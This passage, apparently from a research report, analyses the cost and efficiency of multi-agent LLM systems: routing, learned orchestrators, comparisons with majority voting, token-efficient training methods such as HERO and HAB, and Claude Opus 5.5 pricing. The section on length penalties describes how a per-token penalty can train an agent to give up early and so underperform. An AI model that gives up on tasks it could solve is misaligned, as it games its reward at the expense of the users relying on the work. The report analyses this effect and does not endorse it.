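If each agent has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 16 agents succeeds 81% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. A majority vote would not help when only one agent in ten is right, but Lean can identify a valid proof. Agents that share a model tend to fail on the same problems, so the real benefit is smaller than calculated.

Checking also reduces how much the orchestrator has to read. Once Lean has accepted a proof, the orchestrator needs only a record that the proof exists. If each record is a 50-token database entry, a million-token context window holds 20,000 of them, compared with 200 full reports of 5,000 tokens each.

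Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. An unfaithful intermediate statement may waste tokens, but it can't make the final theorem false, because Lean also checks how the proof uses it. So only the final statement and the definitions it uses have to be faithful. For the August proof, a separate program confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib.

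The checker itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a very short, invalid proof of the theorem appear correct. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and two independent checkers accepted the August proof. Still, a team that makes thousands of attempts until the checker accepts one is more likely to trigger such a bug by accident than a small team.

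The size of the token budget matters too. The predicted ceiling of three or four agents was for a team sharing 4,800 tokens, while the November agents averaged two million each. A single agent writing 80 tokens per second would need about 290 days to produce as much as that team did. It might need far fewer tokens because it wouldn't have to coordinate, but even a tenth as many would take about a month.

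## Running only the agents and models a task needs

Few tasks need 1,000 agents, and many don't need a team at all. With selective activation, a company can use an expensive team for hard tasks and still pay little for easy ones, as long as choosing what to run is accurate and takes little compute.

Developers can limit what runs at three levels. At the lowest level, inside a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router picks a few blocks of parameters, called experts, to process each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models Tran and Kiela tested, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. At the next level, a separate router sends easy queries to a cheaper model and hard ones to a stronger model. At the highest level, a controller chooses which agents to run. A mixture-of-experts router gets feedback on every token during training, while a controller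 of agents usually gets one result per finished task, so it has far less to learn from.

### When to try the cheap path first

Suppose a system tries a cheap path first and escalates to an expensive one if the answer looks wrong. Let r be the cost of the router that makes this decision, c the cost of the cheap path, C the cost of the expensive path and q the share of tasks escalated. The average cost per task is r + c + qC. Always taking the expensive path costs C, so trying the cheap one first saves money if

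q < 1 − (r + c) / C

Anthropic's teams typically use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents. At that ratio, if the router uses no tokens, trying a single agent first uses fewer tokens than sending every task to the team, unless more than about 73% of tasks go on to the team. A router that chooses before any attempt uses fewer still, r + (1 − q)c + qC per task, where r is the router's own tokens, q is the share of tasks sent to the team, and c and C are the tokens that a single agent and a team use per task. However, it has to estimate difficulty from the question alone.

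Real prices can be much further apart. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 166 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. With one attempt per question, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 70.5% for $0.19 ($1.14 per 1,000 questions), and GPT-5 scored 87.1% for $7.24 ($43.61 per 1,000). If checking GPT-OSS's answers cost another $1 per 1,000 questions, trying it first would be cheaper than using GPT-5 for everything unless more than 95% of questions still had to go to GPT-5.

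Now suppose the check accepts 80% of the right answers and, by mistake, 20% of the wrong ones. These rates are invented. Out of 1,000 questions:

| GPT-OSS's answer | Accepted | Escalated to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 564 | 141 |
| Wrong | 59 | 236 |
| Total | 623 | 377 |

The bill is $1 + $1.14 + 0.377 × $43.61, or $18.58, a saving of $25.03. But the system has accepted 59 wrong answers. GPT-5 would also have missed some of the 623 accepted questions, say 29, so routing adds 30 mistakes. If d is the net share of tasks that routing gets wrong and L is the cost of a mistake, routing pays only if

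(1 − q)C − r − c > dL

In the example, that means a mistake must cost less than about 83 cents. Many mistakes in customer service or legal work cost far more.

A weaker model isn't always cheaper. On the web research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4o scored 64.5% for $33.10, while GPT-5 scored 83.3% for $12.70. A router that saved GPT-5 for the hard questions and sent the rest to GPT-4o would cost more and be less accurate than using GPT-5 for every question.

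### A new team for every query

*Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaAS, a system that assembles a team for each query. It builds each team from ready-made procedures, such as a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, a vote among five answers or a debate, and can stack them in up to four layers. The "agentic supernet" is the set of all possible combinations, along with the probability of choosing each one.

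At each layer, a small network scores every procedure, based on the query and the procedures already chosen. The system runs procedures from the highest score down until their scores add up to more than 0.3. If the top score is 0.4, only that procedure runs, but if the top scores are 0.2, 0.08 and 0.05, all three run. One of the options is to stop, so an easy query can skip the remaining layers.

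Training maximizes the expected value of

U − λC

where U measures whether the answer is right, C is the token cost and λ sets how much cost matters. For each training question, the system samples four teams and gives each one a weight:

weight = (team's share of the four teams' total correctness) − λ × (team's share of their total cost)

Teams with higher weights become more likely. Zhang and colleagues compared the result with other systems on 486 competition mathematics problems, using GPT-4o mini throughout.

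| System | Accuracy | Cost of running | Cost of training or search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 48.5% | $6.76 | none |
| DyLAN | 48.6% | $2.89 | $13.01 |
| MacNet | 45.2% | $2.35 | none |
| AFlow | 51.3% | $1.66 | $22.50 |
| GPTSwarm | 47.9% | $0.93 | $7.02 |
| MaAS | 51.8% | $0.42 | $3.38 |

The paper's main claim is that MaAS costs only 6% to 45% as much to run as its rivals. The 6% matches the comparison with debate ($0.42 against $6.76), and the 45% matches the one with GPTSwarm ($0.42 against $0.93). These figures depend heavily on how wasteful the rivals are. The cost table also omits the most obvious rival, a vote among five answers, which scored 47.9%.

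Switching off parts of MaAS gives a better measure of what selection saves. When trained without the cost term, MaAS cost 49% more per mathematics problem and 37% more per coding problem, with almost the same accuracy. Without the option to stop early, it cost 21% and 65% more, respectively. These savings are decent but much smaller than the headline result.

### Choosing one agent at a time

*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained orchestrator, the "puppeteer," that chooses the next agent after seeing what the earlier ones produced. It can also choose to end the run. Each agent combines a model, a way of reasoning and a set of tools. The puppeteer picks agents from a fixed pool, whereas Moonshot's trained orchestrator creates its own workers.

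The reward at the last step T is r − λC_T, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The orchestrator calculates earlier rewards backward from there:

R_t = γR_{t+1} − λC_t, with C_t = F · log(1 + t/φ)

Here γ is 0.99, λ is 0.1, φ is the maximum number of steps and F reflects the computation a step uses. Later steps carry a larger penalty, which encourages the orchestrator to finish early. If F is 1 and the maximum is four steps, the reward for a right answer is 0.93 after two steps and 0.79 after four. If the chance of being right after two steps is 70%, two more steps are worthwhile only if they raise it to at least 84%.

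With a pool of large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B, training raised the average score on four benchmarks from 0.689 to 0.773. The best rival listed for that pool, AFlow, scored 0.690. With a mixed pool of small models, the average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and scores on software writing and hard arithmetic fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* points out that in designs like this the agents' own skills are fixed, so the orchestrator can only make better use of the pool it has.

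Token use fell during training in almost every setting. The orchestrator learned to stop sooner when the agents ran on large models, and mostly switched to agents that use fewer tokens when they ran on small ones. But Dang and colleagues measure these savings against the untrained orchestrator, which doesn't establish that the system uses less compute than competing systems. The orchestrator also starts from a 70-billion-parameter model, at least five times the size of any agent in the small pool, so r is far from negligible.

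The puppeteer can explore up to three paths in parallel and take a majority vote. None of the baselines uses simple majority voting, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing agents well and how much from sampling several answers.

### Keeping a team that works

MaAS designs a team for every query and then discards it. *MetaAgent* (2025) found that designing a team for each case costs more than designing one for a whole type of task. ASpec (Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues, *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems*, 2026) falls between these two approaches, keeping its current team until a controller calls for a new one.

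Before deployment, a language model called the Architect designs specialist agents, combines the promising ones and keeps up to five. On GPQA's science questions, separate runs repeatedly produced specialists in chemistry, biology and physics. Each specialist then works through training questions and stores notes on what it learned.

After that, the controller makes one decision per question, to retain the team or ask the Architect for another. It compares a numerical summary of the question with one of the current team. Its training maximizes

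E[Σ γ^t R_t]

where R_t is the reward on question t and γ, which is below 1, gives later questions less weight. The Architect's own objective is U − λC + V, with V the expected value of future questions. A team that will also suit the next few questions is therefore worth more than one that suits only the current question.

Vu and colleagues replaced the controller with several alternatives on GPQA, using Gemini 2.0 Flash:

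| Decision rule | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained controller | 62.8% | $0.88 |
| New team for every question | 62.7% | $2.00 |
| Language model decides | 62.5% | $3.74 |
| Coin flip | 58.3% | $1.05 |
| Fixed team of all specialists | 61.0% | $1.28 |

The controller cut the cost by 56% compared with designing a new team for every question, with no loss of accuracy. Asking a language model whether to keep the team cost more than redesigning it every time (third row), which shows how much r matters.

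Unlike the MaAS and puppeteer papers, the ASpec paper also compares its system's cost with that of voting. A vote among several answers scored 57.1% for $0.85. ASpec scored 5.7 points higher at nearly the same running cost, plus $1.38 for training. Most of that gain came from the specialists. Without them, ASpec scored 57.4% and cost $2.26, because the Architect built large, redundant teams to compensate. With only one specialist, it scored 58.8%. Voting was a weak baseline on this test, since a single step-by-step attempt scored 58.2%.

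In the same experiment, MaAS scored 57.8% for $2.07. It scored 3.5 points lower than AFlow and cost 31% more, although in its own paper it cost a quarter as much as AFlow.

### Five samples and a vote

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six systems that design or select teams automatically, including MaAS, against a majority vote among five answers from one model. They used four models and five benchmarks. The table gives accuracy and total cost with GPT-5. The last column shows the best of the six systems, chosen after the results were known, which favors the automatic systems.

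| Benchmark | One attempt | Vote of five | Best automatic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.1%, $7 | 87.4%, $46 | 87.0%, $39 (MaAS) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 83.3%, $13 | 83.9%, $67 | 81.6%, $126 (MaAS) |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software bugs) | 43.9%, $15 | 57.1%, $286 | 56.0%, $227 (DyLAN) |
| HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics) | 29.9%, $34 | 33.9%, $116 | 38.2%, $1,288 (MAS-Zero) |
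| SMFR (stock trades) | 48.5%, $147 | 57.0%, $478 | 63.0%, $910 (MAS-Orchestra) |

On three of the five benchmarks, none of the six systems beat the vote. The paper's headline figure is that they cost up to ten times as much. With GPT-5, they cost from 0.3 to more than 20 times as much as the vote, but the median was 1.9, and a third of the cases were cheaper. These costs include searching for a design. A company would pay for that search once and use the design on many more than a few hundred questions, so the figures overstate the long-run cost of systems such as AFlow.

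*PACE* calculates that the automatic systems in this study scored, on average, 0.7 points below a single attempt and 4.1 points below the vote. Across the studies it audits, 53 of the 123 team results that beat a single attempt did not beat repeated sampling. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, and the original papers on selective activation often used an easy one.

Voting can be wasteful too. On the first two benchmarks in the table, single GPT-5 attempts scored within 0.6 points of the vote at less than a fifth of the cost. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) explains that when a model usually answers correctly, extra samples are nearly identical and add no new information. For such questions, running one strong model once is often the cheapest sensible choice.

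The main exception is HLE-Maths, where MAS-Orchestra beat the GPT-5 vote by 3.7 points at 1.3 times the cost, while MAS-Zero beat it by 4.3 points at 11 times the cost. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MaAS scored 34.5% and the vote scored 26.2%, at almost the same cost. That was a single run on 168 problems, so the gap is 14 problems.

Jwalapuram and colleagues suspect that elaborate teams help only when the underlying model is strong enough. With GPT-4o, none of the six teams beat the vote's 4.8% on HLE-Maths. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise finds that when the model is too weak, a more sophisticated design brings no benefit and may raise the cost. This qualifies the 45% rule, because a model that gets almost everything wrong may add nothing useful to a team.

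### Does learned selection carry over to new tasks?

Zhang and colleagues report that MaAS transfers well. A version trained on school mathematics scored 51.0% on the competition problems, compared with 51.8% for one trained on those problems. Moving the supernet from GPT-4o mini to Llama 3.1 70B raised Llama's score from 31.9% to 43.0%. But they report only accuracy for these tests, not cost. Much of the benefit could come from procedures such as voting and revision, which help many models whatever the controller chooses.

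Jwalapuram and colleagues retrained MaAS for each benchmark and examined its controller's choices with GPT-5. On BrowseComp-Plus, the controller chose a single direct call 74.2% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, it spread its choices fairly evenly over all the options and made six calls per question. The training weights explain both results. If all four sampled teams answer correctly, each has a quarter of the total correctness, so the first term of the weights favors none of them and only cost separates them. The controller therefore learns to pick the cheapest option when costs differ a lot, but stays close to its starting point when they differ little.

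So the better the model, the less useful this kind of training is on questions the model already answers correctly. Harder questions would help, because some teams would fail on them.

The most direct test of transfer used MAS-Orchestra's published orchestrator without retraining it. The orchestrator can choose a single attempt, a vote, a cycle of self-criticism and revision, or a debate. It almost never chose a single attempt or a vote. It also didn't match effort to difficulty, since it chose debate for 84.9% of the GPQA-Diamond questions but only 79.2% of the much harder HLE-Maths problems.

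ASpec's specialists seem to transfer better. Teams made up only of specialists trained on a different benchmark matched or slightly beat the full system. This is evidence that the specialists' instructions and notes are useful elsewhere, but it is little evidence about the controller. Vu and colleagues found that on MMLU, a broad exam, the controller sometimes asked for a new team when the old one would have been good enough, which wastes money even when it doesn't affect the answer.

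### A team designed by hand

Jwalapuram and colleagues designed the SMFR benchmark to suit teams of agents. Each of its 588 problems contains price tables for several stocks and the trades of two to six investors. The task is to work out when each investor could have reached a target profit, and who reached it first or last. The calculations for different investors are independent, so agents can do them in parallel.

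They also designed a team for it by hand. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors and targets, another finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the arithmetic. An ordinary Python program assigns the work and compares the results, so choosing which agent to activate uses no tokens.

| Model | Vote of five | Hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0%, $478 | 96.5%, $555 |
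| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1%, $15 | 36.1%, $5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.1%, $170 | 22.6%, $245 |

The strongest model gained the most, although its score with one attempt, 48.5%, was already above the 45% cutoff. The weakest model gained almost nothing because it kept making retrieval and arithmetic errors. A team that fits the task can therefore produce a large gain even where the 45% rule predicts none.

A fixed pipeline works here because every problem has the same structure, which the designers knew in advance. A company with thousands of similar invoices or insurance claims is in the same position and may not need a learned controller. It may not need a team either, because the Python program did part of the reasoning, and Jwalapuram and colleagues didn't compare the team with a single agent that could write and run such a program itself.

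## Training agents to reason with fewer tokens

A controller can save money by running fewer agents, but those agents may still waste tokens on repeated searches and needless reasoning. Several research groups have tried to train agents to avoid this waste. The obvious method is reinforcement learning with a penalty for tokens, so that a model gets the highest reward when it solves a task with few tokens.

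A per-token penalty can train an agent to give up. Suppose a solved task scores 1 point and each million tokens used subtracts 0.1. An agent that expects to need another 4.5 million tokens should continue only if its chance of success is above 45%. A small model that uses that many tokens per task and solves a third of its tasks would score higher, on average, by giving up at once.

### Solving the task comes first

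*Doing More with Less Tokens* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HERO, a training method for coding agents meant to avoid this. It builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes 16 attempts at each training task, and an attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes an attempt's steps more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

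HERO adds a second term for efficiency:

A = A_res + w · A_eff, with w = λ · (p − τ) / (1 − τ)

Here A_res is the ordinary GRPO advantage, A_eff measures how efficient the attempt was, and p is the share of the 16 attempts that succeeded. In most runs λ is 0.3 and τ is 0.6. When p is below τ, w is zero, so training doesn't push the model to save tokens on tasks it often fails. A further rule prevents successful attempts from getting a negative advantage and failed attempts from getting a positive one.

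The table shows the advantage for each of two successful attempts, a frugal one and a wasteful one, with invented efficiency scores of +0.5 and −1.5 respectively.

| Attempts that succeeded | w | Frugal success | Wasteful success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 16 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 12 of 16 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| 15 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 16 of 16 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |

When all 16 attempts succeed, plain GRPO provides no training signal because every attempt has the same score, but HERO can still train the model to favor attempts that use fewer tokens.

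### Wasteful attempts and wasteful turns

The efficiency score has one part for the whole attempt and one for each turn. For the whole attempt, HERO compares its token count c with B, the median for attempts that had the same outcome:

u = 1 − tanh(max(c/B − 1, 0))

An attempt at or below the median length gets the full score of 1, so an agent gains nothing by being extremely brief. The score falls to 0.54 at 1.5 times the median and to 0.24 at twice the median. HERO then standardizes these scores within the group. It compares failures only with other failures because they tend to be longer, so a single median would mostly reward success, which is already rewarded.

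For individual turns, HERO uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the ten most likely next tokens, where p is each token's probability. H is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and about 2.3 when all ten are equally likely. HERO averages H over all the tokens in a turn.

Li and colleagues found that low-entropy turns were more likely to repeat the previous tool call, cause a tool error or belong to a run of at least 15 turns spent only reading and searching. This makes sense because repeated text is easy to predict. HERO gives the 20% of turns with the lowest entropy in each group a penalty of −tanh(1 − h/q), where h is the turn's entropy and q is the cutoff for the lowest 20%. For example, a turn with half the cutoff entropy gets −0.46.

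Penalizing low-entropy turns during training worked better than the alternatives that Li and colleagues tried. On SWE-bench Verified, their smallest model solved 40.0% of tasks with 4.5 million tokens each when training penalized low-entropy turns, 36.8% with 5.4 million when it penalized random turns, and 36.0% with 6.0 million when it penalized high-entropy turns. Still, a low-entropy turn isn't necessarily wasted, because running the tests again can be both predictable and useful.

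### Fewer turns, but no less writing

Li and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models on 640 tasks, then tested them on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. The agents ran in Claude Code, with web access and helper agents switched off. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the millions of tokens used per task, averaged over three runs. The token counts include everything an agent reads, cached or not.

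| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, Verified | 32.8%, 4.5 | 37.4%, 6.8 | 40.0%, 4.5 |
| 9B, Verified | 45.0%, 4.5 | 47.0%, 5.9 | 49.2%, 3.5 |
| 35B, Verified | 57.2%, 2.9 | 59.2%, 5.2 | 60.6%, 2.7 |
| 4B, Multilingual | 20.0%, 4.0 | 22.0%, 7.6 | 24.3%, 4.5 |
| 9B, Multilingual | 29.3%, 4.3 | 31.0%, 6.0 | 34.0%, 4.1 |
| 35B, Multilingual | 40.3%, 3.2 | 43.0%, 5.4 | 45.0%, 2.9 |

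Training with HERO reduces the models' token use by only 5%. The headline reduction of 39.8% is relative to training with GRPO, which increases token use by 58%. HERO also raises the average share of tasks solved from 37.4% to 42.2%, so tokens per solved task fall by 16%.

HERO uses fewer tokens than GRPO because its agents take fewer turns, and they reread the history on every turn. On Verified, HERO's agents averaged 65.6 turns and GRPO's averaged 94.8, though both wrote about 27,000 tokens per task. Output made up 0.4% of the 4B model's tokens before training and 0.6% after HERO, which is an increase from about 18,000 tokens per task to about 27,000. Under a budget that counts only completion tokens, like the one Yang and Shi used for customer service, HERO would look no more efficient than GRPO.

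With cached tokens priced at a tenth of the input price, the 4B model cost the same per task after training as before, but it solved 7.2 percentage points more of the tasks.

The choice of harness mattered nearly as much. Moving the untrained 4B model from Claude Code to a simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, raised its score from 32.8% to 39.5% and cut its token use from 4.5 to 4.0 million. HERO added another 3.5 points in mini-SWE-agent but saved no tokens.

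### Budgeting before the first step

In *Thinking Economically*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to estimate, before it starts on a problem, how much reasoning the problem needs. Their Hierarchical Adaptive Budgeter (HAB) handles mathematics problems answered in a single turn without tools, so the only tokens to budget are the ones the model writes.

In its first stage, HAB learns to label problems as short, medium or long. A stronger model, Qwen-Max, solves each training problem using different numbers of steps, and the correct solution with the fewest steps determines the label. Given a new problem, the trained model predicts a label and gets a matching instruction, such as to use three or four steps.

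The second stage concerns the length of each step. HAB treats steps that are hard to predict as difficult and lets them keep more of their tokens. HERO relies on a similar idea when it penalizes predictable turns. HAB's training minimizes

α_qual · L_qual + α_eff · L_eff

where L_qual is the model's error in predicting the solution after some tokens have gone, L_eff is the average share of tokens kept, and the two weights add up to 1. To set the weights, HAB cuts the share kept by another 0.05 and measures the slope φ, which is the rise in L_qual divided by 0.05. The weight on efficiency is then

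α_eff = σ(−kφ + b)

where σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. Take k = 1 and b = 0 as an illustration. If the cut raises L_qual from 1.00 to 1.20, φ is 4 and α_eff is only 0.02, so training protects quality. If L_qual rises to just 1.01, α_eff is 0.45 and training pushes harder for brevity. The cutting happens only in training, and the finished model is supposed to write economically by itself.

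Gao and colleagues compared HAB with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with O1-Pruner, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to shorten answers. The table gives accuracy and tokens written per problem.

| Model and test | Step by step | O1-Pruner | HAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 93.9%, 283 | 84.6%, 199 | 95.2%, 211 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 83.2%, 245 | 79.2%, 205 | 87.2%, 232 |
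| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 79.5%, 482 | 69.2%, 351 | 82.1%, 327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 46.2%, 573 | 47.4%, 382 | 51.3%, 425 |

HAB saved between 5% and 32% of the tokens without losing accuracy. The accuracy gains on MATH500 mean little, because the test set had only 78 problems and Qwen's gain was two problems. It is also unclear how much the predicted labels help. With the label fixed at the setting that uses the fewest tokens, Qwen scored 95.0% on GSM8K with 173 tokens. It solved one problem fewer than with full HAB and used 18% fewer tokens. For Llama, predicting the labels raised accuracy on GSM8K by 2.8 points over the fixed label.

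### Deciding at each turn whether to plan

HAB makes its main decision once, but an agent learns more about its task as it goes. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called SR²AM to decide at every turn whether to plan and how far ahead. A plan lists proposed actions and the expected result of each. An agent looking for the year a company's founder was born might plan two searches, with the founder's name as the expected result of the first, and plan again only if that search doesn't return the name.

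The model's choice of action a in a situation s breaks down into three parts:

p(a | s) = Σ p(a | s, c) · p(c | s, u) · p(u | s)

Here u is the decision about planning, c is the plan, and the sum covers all possible decisions and plans. The model first learns to imitate examples with this structure, then is trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and the right format. Training does not penalize token use, so any reduction in tokens has to come from the structure.

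The 30-billion-parameter version of SR²AM averaged 71.3% on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, data tables and web research, and wrote 5,518 tokens per task. MiroThinker-v1.5, an agent of the same size, scored 74.2% but wrote 11,295 tokens per task, about twice as many. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

Tests that removed one component at a time are more informative. Before reinforcement learning, SR²AM scored 66.6% with 4,925 tokens. A version that could not skip planning used 11% more tokens and scored 1.4 points lower, a drop that could be due to chance. But a model trained on the same teacher's ordinary reasoning, without plans, scored 65.3% with only 3,844 tokens, so planning increased token use at that stage.

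The benefit appeared during reinforcement learning. After 400 steps, the 8-billion-parameter SR²AM scored 56.2%, compared with 47.6% for an ordinary version of the same base model, and used 34.1% fewer tokens. The ordinary model's reasoning kept getting longer, until 22.4% of its attempts ran out of context. SR²AM started with an advantage from the examples it had imitated, which may explain part of its lead. When Deng and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same number of examples, the structure raised scores by only 1.2 to 3.5 points.

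### What a length penalty can cost

Li and colleagues also trained their 4B model without the rules that put solving the task first, and with several token-saving methods from other groups. The last row shows the original model with a limit on its number of turns.

| Training | Verified | Tokens (millions) | Multilingual | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 4.5 | 20.0% | 4.0 |
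| HERO | 40.0% | 4.5 | 24.3% | 4.5 |
| HERO without the solve-first rules | 29.2% | 2.1 | 17.0% | 2.3 |
| OTC-GRPO (fewer tool calls) | 32.4% | 4.0 | 17.0% | 3.2 |
| LASER (target for length) | 33.2% | 3.4 | 21.7% | 4.8 |
| SlimSearcher | 37.6% | 6.3 | 21.0% | 6.4 |
| None, with a turn limit | 29.0% | 3.0 | 16.7% | 3.1 |

Without the solve-first rules, training halved the model's token use but left it worse at fixing bugs than before training. The agent may have learned to give up early or to start editing before it had read enough code, but Li and colleagues don't report how its attempts ended. The agent trained with HERO used fewer tokens on failed attempts than the one trained with GRPO, which might mean that it wasted less effort or gave up sooner. Since it solved more tasks overall, any early quitting seems to have done little harm.

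Whether the loss matters depends on how much a fix is worth. The model without the rules used about 7 million tokens per solved task, and HERO used about 11 million. HERO used about 22 million extra tokens for each additional bug it fixed. A developer with reliable tests might prefer the model without the rules and send the bugs it fails to fix to a stronger model.

Similarly, O1-Pruner lost accuracy in three of Gao and colleagues' four comparisons, by as much as 10 points. But in both studies the researchers ran the competing methods themselves, and Li and colleagues applied some of them to much longer tasks than those methods were designed for.

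### Harder tasks, stronger models and adjustable effort

Training with HERO reduced the models' token use by 10% on Verified but did not reduce it on Multilingual, the harder benchmark, where every model scored lower. That follows from HERO's design, which does not push the model to save tokens on tasks it usually fails. HAB's tests provide little evidence about hard problems, because Gao and colleagues left out any that Qwen-Max couldn't solve.

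HERO looks better when compared at roughly equal accuracy. With a turn limit, the trained 4B model solved 36.0% of Verified tasks using 3.1 million tokens, while the original model without a limit solved 32.8% using 4.5 million. So a developer content with the original success rate could use about 31% fewer tokens. On Multilingual, the saving was just over a fifth.

The largest HERO model, with 35 billion parameters, used 7% to 9% fewer tokens than it did before training, so larger models still saved tokens. But that model is far weaker than the best commercial ones, and none of these methods has been tried on a team of agents.

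Commercial models offer a simpler control, a reasoning-effort setting that developers can change for each job. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, found that Claude Opus 5 wrote about eight times as many tokens at its maximum setting as at its lowest on a test of professional tasks. Its ratings varied by 407 Elo points across the settings, a gap that means judges would prefer the output from the higher-rated setting about 91% of the time.

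Raising a model's effort setting doesn't always improve its results. On Vibe Code Bench, Opus 5 scored 76.7% at low effort, 82% at medium and 89.8% at high, but 88.3% and 88.4% at the two higher settings, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Vals AI, which ran the test, found that the model wrote more complicated programs with more errors at the top settings. The drop of about 1.5 points could be chance, but paying for maximum effort on this kind of work is probably a waste of money.

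### Where the 40% saving on Opus 5.5 comes from

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, explains that the figure is for typical workloads at default settings and combines lower prices with fewer tokens per task. These are the prices per million tokens:

| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Cut |
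|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $5.00 | $4.00 | 20% |
| Output | $25.00 | $20.00 | 20% |
| Writing to the cache | $6.25 | $5.00 | 20% |
| Reading from the cache | $0.50 | $0.20 | 60% |

If cache reads make up a share s of the Opus 5 bill, the new prices alone cut the bill by a fraction 0.6s + 0.2(1 − s), or 0.2 + 0.4s. The last column of the next table shows the percentage by which use of every kind of token would also have to fall to bring the total saving to 40%.

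| Cache reads as a share of the Opus 5 bill | Saving from prices alone | Further cut in tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 25% |
| 25% | 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 40% | none |
| 59.5% | 44% | none |

The last row uses the share that Zhu and colleagues measured in real coding sessions, where a cached token also cost a tenth of a new one. For those sessions, the price change alone more than accounts for the 40%. The invented 50-step coding job from earlier would drop from $2.51 to $1.34, a saving of 47%, for the same number of tokens. Anthropic notes that cache reads make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work, so its "typical workloads" probably include a lot of other work, or the 40% is a cautious figure for coding agents.

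In *Claude Opus 5.5 の「40%安い」は、キャッシュの当たり方で24%にも59%にもなった*, the developer suwa_nobu reports cost savings of 24% to 59%, depending on cache use. Prices alone could produce savings anywhere from 20% to 60%.

Opus 5.5 may also use fewer tokens than Opus 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that in one early test, Opus 5.5 audited and repaired a 200,000-line code base in under three hours, while Opus 5 took more than 20 hours and used 2.5 times as many tokens. This is a single test, and launch-day examples tend to be flattering.

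Longer sessions can cancel out the lower price. In Anthropic's data, reported in Diario TI's *Anthropic reduce el costo de Claude Opus 5.5 para sesiones largas*, the context processed per request in Claude Code grew 2.6-fold between March and September 2026, and model calls per user instruction rose by more than 40%. Together, these increases imply about 3.6 times as much reading per instruction. Even at 60% off, that much cached reading costs nearly 1.5 times as much as before.

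The independent figures aren't enough to confirm the 40%. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* page lists a cost of $5.98 per task, including cached input and hidden reasoning, on its Intelligence Index, a weighted set of tests. The Decoder gives $2.03 for Opus 5 in July. Artificial Analysis changed the tests between those two measurements, so the threefold difference doesn't show that the newer model costs more. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests again in October, when it launched version 5 of the index.

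The $5.98 is also for maximum effort, while Anthropic's claim is for default settings. The index involves much more output than a typical coding session. Opus 5.5 wrote 260 million tokens during the evaluation, which at $20 per million cost $5,200, or 60% of the $8,708 total. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, output was 11% of the cost. Because the index gives less weight to the cheaper cache reads, even comparing both models on the same version of the index at default effort could understate a coding team's savings.

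## Forecasting agent capability from cost and computing capacity

The price cut for Opus 5.5 is part of a longer trend of AI getting cheaper every year. Forecasters use such trends to predict what agents will soon be able to do. But "agent capability" in such a forecast can mean three different things, and a team that uses many tokens may improve only one of them.

### Three kinds of forecast

A forecast can predict the best result agents achieve at any price, the best result at a fixed price, or the amount of work that the available computing capacity can support.

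In an invented example, a single agent solves 60% of tasks at $2 per attempt. A team uses four times as many tokens and solves 65% at $8 per attempt. The available chips can handle a million single-agent attempts a day.

| | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best result at any price | 60% | 65% |
| Best result for $2 per task | 60% | too expensive |
| Tasks solved per day | 600,000 | 162,500 |

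Using a team of agents raises the best result by 5 points but doesn't help a buyer with $2 to spend per task. If every task went to a team, the same chips would solve 73% fewer tasks. Sending only the hardest tasks to teams would reduce that loss. The 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is mainly evidence of what agents can do when cost is not a constraint.

### From a team's cost to a single agent's

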